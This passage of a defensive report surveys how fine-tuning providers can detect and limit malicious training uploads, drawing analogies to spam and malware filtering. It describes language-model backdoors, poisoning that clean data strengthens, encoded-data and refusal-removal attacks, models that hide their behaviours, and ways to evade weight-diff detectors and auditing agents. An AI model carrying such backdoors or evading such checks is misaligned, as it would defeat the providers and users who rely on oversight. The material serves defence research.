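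Comparing uploads would also help a provider catch reused data. With fuzzy checksums of examples from rejected files, it could recognise a lightly edited copy in a later upload, even if the rest of the file was new. This would not help against an adversary's first attempt, but it takes little enough compute to run on every line. Like the patterns from *Botnet Judo*, it would rarely flag unrelated data, provided the list of checksums left out examples from popular public datasets.

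### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples can become more dangerous as the share of clean data grows. In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write number sequences for a user called Michael. They call these sequences the poisoned examples, although none contains a word of German. The clean examples were number sequences that the same model wrote for other users, without the instruction.

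Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps still produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause. When the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the mixture, the rate was zero if the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of it was poisoned.

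Their explanation is that the poisoned examples by themselves are ambiguous. Every one combines a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a trigger (the name Michael), so the model can link German to either. Training favours the task, which is a much larger part of each example, and the link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

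$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises *L* from 0.03 to 0.76. The close match with the experiment is weak evidence because the constants were chosen for illustration, but the model reproduces the general shape of the results.

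The effect also occurred with a harmful trait, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming an evaluation, with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained on these examples alone and 15.7% when the file also contained clean examples. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

This is a problem for dataset-level detection, because the signal can weaken as the danger grows. If each of the 5,000 poisoned examples scored 0.5 too high on some classifier and *t* were 0.1, the poisoned examples alone would give a *z* of about 5. Mixed with 100,000 clean examples, they would make up less than 5% of the file, and *z* would fall to 0.24. A provider that set aside the suspicious examples and trained a test model on them would also be falsely reassured. Adding up influence estimates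 at the original weights would not solve the problem, since each example's value is the same whatever else is in the file.

The researchers ran the language model experiments on two small open-weight models with data they had built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this would happen on a commercial service. The effect disappeared in the German experiment when they replaced the clean number sequences with general instruction data, or when they removed the names from all the prompts. They suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the data's source before mixing it, but have not tested this as a defence. Doing so could also help honest customers who combine data from several sources without knowing that one is flawed.

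Checks on data also miss attacks that don't come through the data. Even a perfect check of the uploaded file would not find a backdoor already in the base model. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Small uploads

Dataset-level detection may work better on very small files than their size would suggest. Ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and so few are a poor basis for statistics, but an adversary who relies on them probably needs most or all of them to be harmful. If all ten are harmful and *t* is 0.1, *z* is three times *d*. Examples that score 2 too high would then give a *z* of 6, far higher than 100 such examples would give in a file of 10,000.

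The objection is stronger when each example looks nearly normal. If *d* is 0.5, ten examples give a *z* of only 1.5, while 10,000 equally suspicious ones would give about 5. Small files also contain too little repetition for some methods, as the results for short stock-market spam show. But a provider can have its best model read all ten examples closely, and could require more examples per job.

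### Split uploads

An adversary might instead divide the data among several jobs. This would hide the data well if legitimate datasets all had the same average. Splitting the file of 10,000 from the first example into 100 files would reduce each file's *z* from 2.0 to 0.2, though a provider that recombined the files would recover the original signal. When *t* is 0.1, splitting makes little difference, because *z* is only 0.2 even when the files are recombined.

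Splitting also has a drawback for the adversary, because ten models each trained on a tenth of the data are not equivalent to one model trained on all of it. The data must eventually affect the same model, so if a service lets customers train a fine-tuned model further, the provider should judge everything that model has been trained on, including files that passed earlier. Clarke and colleagues' findings are another reason to do this, although they mixed the two kinds of data within a single training run.

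Adversaries can also use separate accounts to try out different versions of a file. Recognising that these versions are related partly depends on linking the accounts, but the content can also help. Pitsillidis and colleagues noted that spammers might try to defeat their spam filter by giving each infected computer a template with unique features, so that a pattern learned from one computer would not match spam from the others. This would be relatively easy for spammers to do. The researchers left the problem of learning from several computers at once to future work, in case spammers did this.

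### Customer privacy

Comparing uploads seems to require keeping customers' data, which some providers promise not to do. Mail filtering had a similar conflict. According to Pitsillidis and colleagues, sharing information about spam worked well when one organisation could gather it centrally, such as lists of computers known to send it. Efforts that required organisations to exchange mail samples floundered, even when they would have shared only statistics. Researchers had trouble too. Haider and colleagues briefly recorded a real stream of email but kept only the spam, and used public messages and newsletters in place of the legitimate mail.

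The checksum network avoided much of this difficulty because its servers exchange only checksums of bulk mail, not the messages themselves. A fine-tuning provider could likewise delete a rejected file and keep its checksums. This would not fully protect customers, since anyone who holds a checksum can test whether a guessed text matches it. The provider could also recognise only copies and near-copies of the file, not new files with the same purpose.

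Some dataset-level checks require storing even less data. To calculate an average or count high scores, a provider can keep running totals and discard each batch after scoring it. This would work even when the customer sends data in batches during training, as Fireworks allows. To estimate *t*, the provider needs to keep only one average per upload. Clustering, however, requires keeping a representation of every example at least until the job ends.

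## Testing the trained model together with its data

Checks on the data can only predict what training will do to a model. After training, the provider can question the model to see what training did. Similarly, when disguised code became hard to judge by reading it, malware researchers started running suspicious programs to observe their behavior.

### Running malware in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually simulated, that runs a suspicious program and records its behaviour. At first, analysts used sandboxes to help them examine files by hand. But McAfee, an antivirus company, reported receiving more than 600,000 new samples a day in 2018, far too many to examine this way. According to *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), automated sandboxes had by then become the core of malware detection.

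Malware writers responded with programs that look for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if they find any. Other programs wait before doing anything harmful, because an automated sandbox can spend only a limited time on each file.

To measure how often malware tries to evade analysis, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran 183,340 Windows programs through a tool that recognises and counters 53 evasion techniques. More than 40% of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one technique, up from about 30% in 2016. These figures count attempts whether or not they would have worked, and leave out undocumented techniques. Four of the techniques were also common in legitimate programs, so finding one of them does not prove that a program is malicious.

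Malware writers can also lose victims by avoiding the sandbox. Only about 20% of recent samples checked whether they were running on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and this check had become less common. Maffia and colleagues think it declined because many companies now run their servers on virtual machines, so malware that won't run on them misses valuable targets.

Defenders can also make the sandbox more realistic. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes how defenders hid the traces of virtual machines, malware writers began using small differences in timing to detect sandboxes, and defenders then moved to better simulations and physical machines. Another approach is to run the same program in several environments and compare the results. Researchers say a program has a "split personality" if it behaves differently when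 it detects analysis.

### Models that misbehave only on a trigger

A model with a trigger behaves normally by default and misbehaves only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. It can therefore pass a test without recognising that it is in one, unlike malware that has to detect a sandbox to evade it.

A more realistic test therefore helps less than a more realistic sandbox does. If a trigger occurs in a share *p* of ordinary prompts, a test of *k* independent prompts includes it at least once with probability

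$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A test of 330 prompts has a 96% chance of including a topic that comes up in one prompt in 100, but only a 3% chance of including a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000. If the trigger is a string of characters that no one would type by accident, testing with ordinary prompts is practically useless.

A provider can give an auditing agent the training file, which often contains the trigger or at least a hint of it, and the original model to compare with the new one. Someone testing an unfamiliar model may have neither.

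### Egler and colleagues' audits

Egler and colleagues gave their agent six tools. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. The sixth tool let the agent adapt this benchmark, for example by adding a trigger suggested by the training data to every instruction. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

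The eight malicious models covered six types of attack: prompts that switch off refusals, encoded data, a small share of harmful data in a legitimate dataset, emergent misalignment, a backdoor and subliminal learning. The five legitimate models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

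The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
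| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent learned almost nothing from questioning the models without seeing the data, because it had little idea what to ask. The standard benchmark alone did better, but missed about four-fifths of the malicious audits at a 1% false positive rate. A provider whose post-training test relies on standard harmful prompts is in a similar position. The agent did much better when it could read the data, form a theory about the attack and test that theory on the model.

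This worked even for encoded data. The agent learned the encoding from a few training examples, used it to question the model and decoded the harmful answers. The summary helped it find small amounts of harmful data in large files, which it tended to miss when it read examples one at a time. With all the tools and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught each attack in at least some of its audits, although it rarely recognised subliminal learning.

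Adding tools did not always improve detection. Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark lowered the detection rate at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding code raised it to 56.2%. At 5% false positives, the same changes made almost no difference. The rate at 1% probably varies so much because it depends on the scores of one or two legitimate audits. If one of them gets a 10, no threshold can catch any malicious models without raising a false alarm.

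The best result is similarly sensitive to the threshold. Flagging scores of 9 or more gave the 56.2% detection rate, compared with 6.2% at zero false positives. If the scores were whole numbers, this means that half of all malicious audits scored exactly 9. An agent slightly more cautious about giving a 9 could have missed most of them.

### Pooling ten audits

Scores for the same model varied between audits, and an agent could give too much weight to one odd example. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving the final score. They tested this using only the training data and questions to the models.

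With no false positives, pooling raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the improvement was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. Pooling probably helped mainly by correcting occasional high scores for legitimate models. Pooling still missed about half of the audits of malicious models, which suggests that some attacks are hard to find with these tools no matter how many times an agent looks.

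### What the rates mean for a service

If one job in a thousand is malicious, a provider that audited 10,000 jobs with Egler and colleagues' best set of tools would catch about 6 of the 10 malicious jobs, miss about 4, and wrongly flag about 100 others. Rejecting every flagged job would mostly punish innocent customers, so the provider would need people to review them. At an hour per job, the reviews would take one person almost three weeks.

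For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one legitimate job in 1,800. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent tests, its true false positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that a detector is this accurate, a provider would therefore need to test it on about 5,300 legitimate jobs without a false alarm.

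Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits on five legitimate models. Even if the audits had been independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, the provider in the example would wrongly flag 500 jobs. Repeated audits of the same model are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater. If an agent always distrusts medical data, auditing the same medical dataset 20 times provides little evidence of how the agent would treat other customers.

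### False alarms that were partly right

Some of the high scores for legitimate models reflected real problems. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca can also weaken a model's refusals. The educational code did not cause broad misalignment, but the model trained on it could still give an attacker working exploits. The high scores for the protein model look more like mistakes, because the agent judged that the data taught false medical information.

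The false positive rate is hard to interpret because Egler and colleagues labelled models by whether the training data came from an attack, but the agent could only judge how the resulting model behaved. A customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards has done nothing wrong, but the provider may still have good reason not to release the model. The provider could, for example, offer to retrain it with added safety data instead of treating the customer as an attacker.

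A capable agent can also break the safeguards of an ordinary model if it tries hard enough. Access to the original model helps because, if the same prompts produce the same harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, the customer's data did not cause them. Egler and colleagues' agent had access to the original model but still sometimes gave legitimate models high risk scores.

### The cost of an audit and attempts to fool it

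An audit that examined the data and questioned the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120. Running ten audits and pooling their results would cost at least $11, less than a tenth of the price of the average job. But Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack cost less than $0.20, so auditing it would cost at least five times as much as the training. A provider that audits every job might have to set a minimum price.

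Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. Given the training data and the ability to question the models, OpenAI's o3 detected the attack in 16.6% of audits of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, raised fewer false alarms but found fewer attacks. Egler and colleagues did not use Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to discuss some of the material. A provider that wants its best model to audit customers' jobs may need a version with different safeguards.

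Egler and colleagues also tried to distract their agent with misleading training data and failed, but they thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The agent has to read text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence the agent as well as the model. A few failed attempts by the agent's own designers are weak evidence that it would withstand such attacks.

### Models that report their own behaviour

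No direct replication of these audits seems to have appeared by December 2026, but researchers have developed other ways to question a fine-tuned model, such as training it to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that made the copies describe those behaviours. The same adapter can then be attached to other models fine-tuned from the same original.

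Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter, whose training included no encoded text, on nine models that answered harmful requests only in encoded form. A program condensed each model's reports into five guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 57.8% of the time, and the adapter succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models.

The adapter also helped an auditing agent on the benchmark from *AuditBench* (2026), which contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. With up to ten guesses per model, the agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best tool that examined a model's internal workings.

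These numbers measure something different from Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, although they look similar. Every model on AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is given that information, while a provider has to determine whether a model has one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters have a high false positive rate and tend to report behaviours from their own training that the model doesn't have. An auditing agent could still use such reports as leads.

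A provider can reduce these errors by using the customer's training data. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a separate adapter for each model they examined. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity on its training data and on ordinary prompts, then trained the adapter to recreate that difference while the model generated a description of itself.

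They compared their method with the introspection adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. Their method produced some correct reports on all eight, while the adapter almost always failed on three. False descriptions of unusual behaviour made up 29% of their method's reports and 59% of the adapter's. But 29% is still too high for a provider to reject a job because of a single report, and their method requires extra training for every model.

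The reports seem to reflect more than the training data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested one model at several stages of training on the same dataset, at most 8% of prompts produced a correct report before the model had properly learned its hidden behaviour, and more than 50% did afterwards. The adapter could also describe dishonesty that had spread beyond the narrow subject of the training data, which would help a provider when data looks harmless but has harmful effects.

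### Comparing the model before and after

Another approach is to compare the original and fine-tuned models directly. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, did this with their weights. If $W_0$ is a table of weights in the original model and $W_1$ the same table after fine-tuning, the change can be written as

$$W_1 - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a simple change that responds to one pattern of internal activity, $v_i$, by producing another, $u_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest terms corresponded to newly learned behaviours, which they could detect by watching for the matching patterns while the model was in use. The method requires neither the trigger nor the training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the method stopped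 up to 100% of triggered requests in tests on existing backdoors, with a false positive rate below 1%.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on a small open-weight model by translating each difference into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, for example, a good method should rank "whale" near the top. In 11 of 12 tests, the best method's top ten included a word describing the hidden behaviour. This test is useful for comparing methods, but a provider could not use it as a detector because they would not know which word to look for.

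They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections were misleading, because the same signs appeared in the controls. Every model on a fine-tuning service has learned something new, and a method can easily detect that without showing that the model is harmful.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then altered the backdoors to avoid detection. One kind of alteration hid them from methods that compare weights, and another hid them from methods that compare internal activity or outputs. No single method withstood both kinds. However, these alterations required control over the training process or the weights, so a customer who only uploads a file would have less opportunity to use them than one whose own code directs the training.

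Some methods need only the models' outputs. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for poisoned models that insert chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever they perform a certain task. Their method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities of each possible next token. If these probabilities are *p* in one model and *q* in the other, the difference is

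$$D = \frac12\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \frac12\sum_t q_t \ln\frac{q_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{p_t+q_t}{2}$$

which is zero if the models agree exactly. The method selects the three tasks with the largest average differences, then looks for new phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's. The second step matters because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities.

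Among 216 poisoned models, stronger attacks were easier to detect. The method flagged few clean models by mistake. But it would miss an attack on a task outside the provider's list, or a model that gives harmful answers without repeating itself.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover the trigger itself by searching for fragments of poisoned training examples that a model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

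### Monitors that read internal activity

A provider that monitors the model after release does not need to guess the trigger. An attacker who wants to benefit from a hidden behaviour must eventually use the trigger, and the provider can check the model's internal activity when that happens.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built such a monitor for models that had learned to answer encoded harmful requests. The monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works like the last step of a moderation classifier but takes as input the fine-tuned model's internal activity after the model processes a request.

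A separate classifier may receive only what looks like nonsense or innocent text, but the fine-tuned model has learned the encoding and must interpret the request to answer it. That interpretation may be close to a conserved feature.

Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on seven encodings and several legitimate datasets. They trained one probe on activity from many of these models and tested it on others. It was at least 96.8% accurate on every encoding, including three absent from its training data. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught almost none of the encoded requests. A Claude judge told to look for encoded text caught all the requests in some encodings but only 45.8% in another.

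The researchers also asked each fine-tuned model to judge the requests itself. Accuracy was at least 87.4% on each encoding, but a provider can't rely on this method because an attacker who chooses the training data could train the model to give false verdicts.

When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on plain text, it had limited success with encodings. Adding examples of just one type of encoding greatly improved its performance on others, so it can generalise, but only after training on some relevant examples. It might not work on a very different attack, and the researchers did not test it against people trying to evade it.

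Monitoring also requires far more decisions than auditing, because a customer may send thousands of requests to one model. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million legitimate requests would produce 1,000 false alarms. A provider could wait to respond until one account triggers several alarms, but an attacker might have received some harmful answers by then.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites similarly strong results for probes on models with deliberately planted triggers. Given a random case where the model was about to misbehave and a random normal case, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Researchers trained some of the probes on general examples that did not include the trigger. These were also controlled experiments in which the attackers did not adapt to the probes.

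### Limiting the damage from data that gets through

A provider can try to train models that learn less from a harmful file instead of detecting the file. *Antibody* sorts these defences by when they act. Some prepare the original model to resist later training, some change the fine-tuning process, and others repair the model afterwards. *Antibody* combines the first two approaches. It adjusts the original model so that harmful examples have little effect on its weights at the start of fine-tuning, then gives examples that appear harmful less influence during training.

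Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, add a penalty during fine-tuning. They choose *K* harmful requests that the original model refuses and record its final internal state $h_0$ for each. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h(x_k)-h_0(x_k)\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{customer}}$ is the usual loss on the customer's data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change in other ways, but training discourages it from changing its internal state on these requests.

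In the main test, 10% of each training file was openly harmful. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 70.7% of the time on average. Four earlier defences reduced this to between 25.1% and 62.5%, and the new method reduced it to 5.7% with only eight anchor requests. Performance on the customers' tasks was about the same as without a defence.

Lu and colleagues also showed why some earlier methods fail. Several try to keep the new weights close to the original ones, but many small changes to the weights can make a model harmful. In one run, the harmful-answer rate rose from 8% to 73% while the distance from the original weights barely changed.

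Other 2026 results suggest caution about new defences that perform well in their developers' tests. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and found that harmfulness rose in all 72 defended training runs as the attack continued. It concludes that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning rather than prevent it. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), which mainly studied image models, found that protection often collapsed when the attacker's data or training method differed from those the defence was designed for. Some researchers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes four kinds in its evaluation.

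These failures are most serious for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can train for as long as they like. A hosted service can limit the length of training and apply a penalty that the customer can't remove. But strict limits hurt honest customers too. *Antibody* reports that a model became both better at the customer's task and less safe when fine-tuned on larger datasets with the same 20% harmful share.

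It is also unclear how well these defences handle the data most likely to get past a screen. Lu and colleagues' main test used openly harmful examples, which a good moderation classifier could catch before training. Their penalty preserves refusals to ordinary harmful requests, but a model could keep refusing those and still comply when a harmful request is encoded or includes a trigger.

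## Accounts, feedback and the cost of repeated attempts

An adversary whose upload fails can usually try again. At its best, Egler and colleagues' agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs. If attempts were independent, an adversary who made five would get at least one past such a screen 94% of the time, and even a screen that catches 95% would be more likely than not to miss at least one in fourteen attempts. The value of a detection rate therefore depends on how much each attempt costs and what the adversary loses by failing.

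### The expected cost of one success

Suppose each attempt costs *c*, the screen catches it with probability *d*, and the adversary loses a further *L* when caught, such as the value of a closed account. One success takes $1/(1-d)$ attempts on average, of which $d/(1-d)$ fail. The expected cost of a success is

$$E = \frac{c}{1-d} + \frac{dL}{1-d} = \frac{c + dL}{1-d}$$

The table uses illustrative prices, with *c* at $5.

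| Detection rate | Nothing lost when caught | $200 lost when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | $11 | $268 |
| 95% | $100 | $3,900 |
| 99% | $500 | $20,300 |

Making attackers lose $200 on each failed attempt against the weakest screen raises their cost per success more than improving that screen's detection rate to 95% with no such loss. A provider with a mediocre detector may therefore gain more by making failure expensive than by improving the detector.

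Repeated attempts may not be independent, because a screen might always catch one kind of attack and always miss another. An adversary who starts with the kind it misses would succeed at once and pay $5, while one who keeps repeating the kind it catches would never succeed. Egler and colleagues' agent was uneven in this way, since it rarely recognised subliminal learning.

Adversaries also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the chance of detection starts at 95% and falls by a tenth of its value after each failure. A success then takes 4.4 attempts on average instead of 20. If the adversary loses $200 with each failure, the expected cost drops from $3,900 to about $700.

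Raising *L* also penalizes customers who are wrongly flagged. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, the detector flags 56 malicious jobs and 999 legitimate ones. If every flag cost the customer $200, adversaries would lose about $11,000 in total and honest customers about $200,000. A severe penalty makes sense only after a person has reviewed the case or when there is more evidence than a single flag.

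### Attempts at current prices

OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1 and $5 per million for GPT-4.1 mini. At the GPT-4.1 price, one pass through 500 examples of 400 tokens each costs $5, and one pass through ten such examples costs ten cents. Together AI, which fine-tunes open-weight models, has a minimum charge of $4 per job, although some models are exempt. A minimum charge can multiply the price of a very small attack while making little difference to a business with a large dataset.

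It has no effect on failed attempts if the provider refunds them. Together AI refunds jobs that fail because of invalid input, and Microsoft waives the charge for jobs that fail its safety checks. If every rejected job is free, the adversary pays *c* only once, and the expected cost becomes

$$E = c + \frac{dL}{1-d}$$

With nothing else to lose, the adversary pays $5 whether the screen catches 56% of attempts or 99%.

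The adversary still has to prepare each new version of the file. If that takes an hour of labour worth $30, one success costs about $68 in labour at a detection rate of 56.2% and $600 at 95%. Labour could easily be the largest cost for someone who revises files by hand, but a small one for someone who has automated the work.

### What a rejection reveals

Every verdict tells the customer something about the screen. The amount depends partly on how predictable the verdict was. If a submission fails with probability *d*, learning whether it passed provides on average

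$$H = -d\log_2 d - (1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

bits of information. This is 0.99 bits at a detection rate of 56.2% and 0.29 bits at 95%, so an adversary learns less from each attempt against a strict screen.

A message that gives a separate pass or fail for each of 13 categories can reveal much more than a single pass or fail, because it has 8,192 possible results instead of two. The difference is smaller in practice, since most failed models probably fail in only a few categories. But a customer who learns that a model failed only for illicit advice knows which kind of training data to examine, and this helps attackers as well as honest customers.

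This is the argument for vague messages, but they also make it harder for honest customers to find faults in their files. If a message gave the line number, a customer with one faulty line in a file of 1,000 could find it after one upload. With only a pass or fail, they could find it in about ten uploads by repeatedly splitting the file in half. Even that may not work if the fault lies in a combination of lines.

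Vague rejection messages also make honest customers look more like adversaries, because trial uploads become their only way to find the problem. A provider that wants to treat repeated attempts as suspicious has to give honest customers another way to find it.

The provider could instead give more detail to customers with more to lose. A company with a long billing history could see the flagged lines, while a new customer would see only the verdict. Someone who hijacked an account would see the same detail as its owner, so the provider might still want to withhold scores and thresholds from everyone.

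Another is human help on request, which the customer with the rejected images received. Adversaries will also ask for help. When Twitter suspended a large number of fake accounts in 2013, 93% of the requests to restore suspended accounts came from fraudulent ones, according to *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013). But only 0.08% of the suspended accounts made a request.

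### Delays and limits on resubmission

Delaying each verdict slows an adversary more than an honest customer because the adversary needs more attempts. If every verdict took three days, an adversary who faced a 95% detection rate and tried one file at a time would wait 60 days on average for a success. An honest customer would usually wait three days, which is still long for a job that may take only half an hour to train.

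The provider could instead return the first verdict at once and add a delay only after a rejection. If the delay started at one day and doubled each time, ten rejections would add up to 1,023 days of delay. A customer with one wrongful rejection would wait a day. This would hurt customers whose legitimate data keeps failing, since five rejections would delay them by a month.

A fixed limit is simpler. Some of Lowd and Meek's simulated attacks needed about 10,000 attempts, which would take one account over 80 years at ten submissions a month. An adversary with 1,000 accounts could make them in a month. Delays and limits therefore work only if the rules make it hard to open many accounts, a problem that people who run mail servers have long faced.

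### Blocking the sender instead of the message

A mail server can refuse a message from a known spammer without reading it. Servers usually did this by blacklisting IP addresses. By 2007, spammers were sending most of their mail through botnets, which gave them a steady supply of new addresses.

To measure how much spam blacklists missed, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala (2007), in *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, collected a month of mail at two spam traps and checked each sender against two well-known blacklists when the message arrived. At one trap, 35% of the 384,521 messages came from addresses on neither list. At the other, 10% did. Some of these addresses were still unlisted a month later. In separate logs from 115 domains, about a tenth of the spamming addresses seen on any given day had never appeared in those logs before.

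Spammers could also use a botnet to send only a few messages from each address to each organisation, so that no single organisation saw enough to report. But each address had to send to many organisations to be useful, and this left a pattern. Ramachandran and colleagues recorded which domains each address sent mail to in a given period and grouped addresses with similar records. Spamming addresses formed large, tight groups, while legitimate senders did not. They could then compare a new address with these groups as soon as it had sent some mail, even if no one had reported it.

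This system, SpamTracker, caught many spammers before any blacklist listed them. The researchers could not confirm from their data that it could fully separate spammers from legitimate senders, and they expected spammers who knew about it to change their sending patterns. SpamTracker still made evasion harder, because a spammer would have to change how the whole campaign worked instead of switching to another address.

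If a fine-tuning service closes a user's account, the user may open another. The new account has no history, but the service may be able to link it to the old one through the user's behavior, such as submitting similar files in the same order. However, a handful of uploads may be too few to show a pattern.

Email providers also gave senders an identity worth keeping. A domain can build a reputation over years, but early email let anyone write any domain in the "from" line. Three standards now address this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC specifies what the receiving server should do when those checks fail.

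Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three, to let people unsubscribe with one click and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google applies the rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. It later reported that those users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. That figure measures compliance more than spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly, although the spammer then risks losing that domain.

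### The market price of an account

Thomas and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was $0.04 per account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day, and their prices barely changed over the ten months.

At that price, the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost $40. A fine-tuning account that needs a working payment method would presumably cost more, but there seems to be no comparable study of such accounts.

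Twitter's defences raised the price by different amounts:

| Defence | What Thomas and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Confirming an email address | Average price rose from $30 to $47 per thousand accounts |
| Solving a CAPTCHA when one IP address registered several accounts | 92% of these attempts failed, but sellers still registered thousands of accounts |
| Confirming a phone number (on Facebook) | $0.45 to $1.50 per account, compared with $0.10 without |

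Phone-verified Facebook accounts cost between 4.5 and 15 times as much as unverified ones. Thomas and colleagues say that phone verification makes accounts cost up to 150 times as much, but that figure compares the most expensive verified Facebook accounts with the cheapest unverified Twitter ones.

The result for CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) is a real example of the cost formula with *L* close to zero. With a detection rate of 92%, a success takes 12.5 attempts on average. Sellers could still make money at four cents an account because each attempt cost them a fraction of a cent. They could also avoid the puzzle by registering from a new IP address, as they did for 65% of the accounts. The largest seller had an estimated 22,000 addresses available on a single day.

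Sellers kept Twitter accounts in stock for a median of 31 days, and one sold accounts that were almost a year old. Sellers advertised age as a benefit because Twitter was slower to suspend older accounts when the evidence against them was weak. A fine-tuning provider that trusts accounts for their age alone would encourage sellers to age accounts in the same way.

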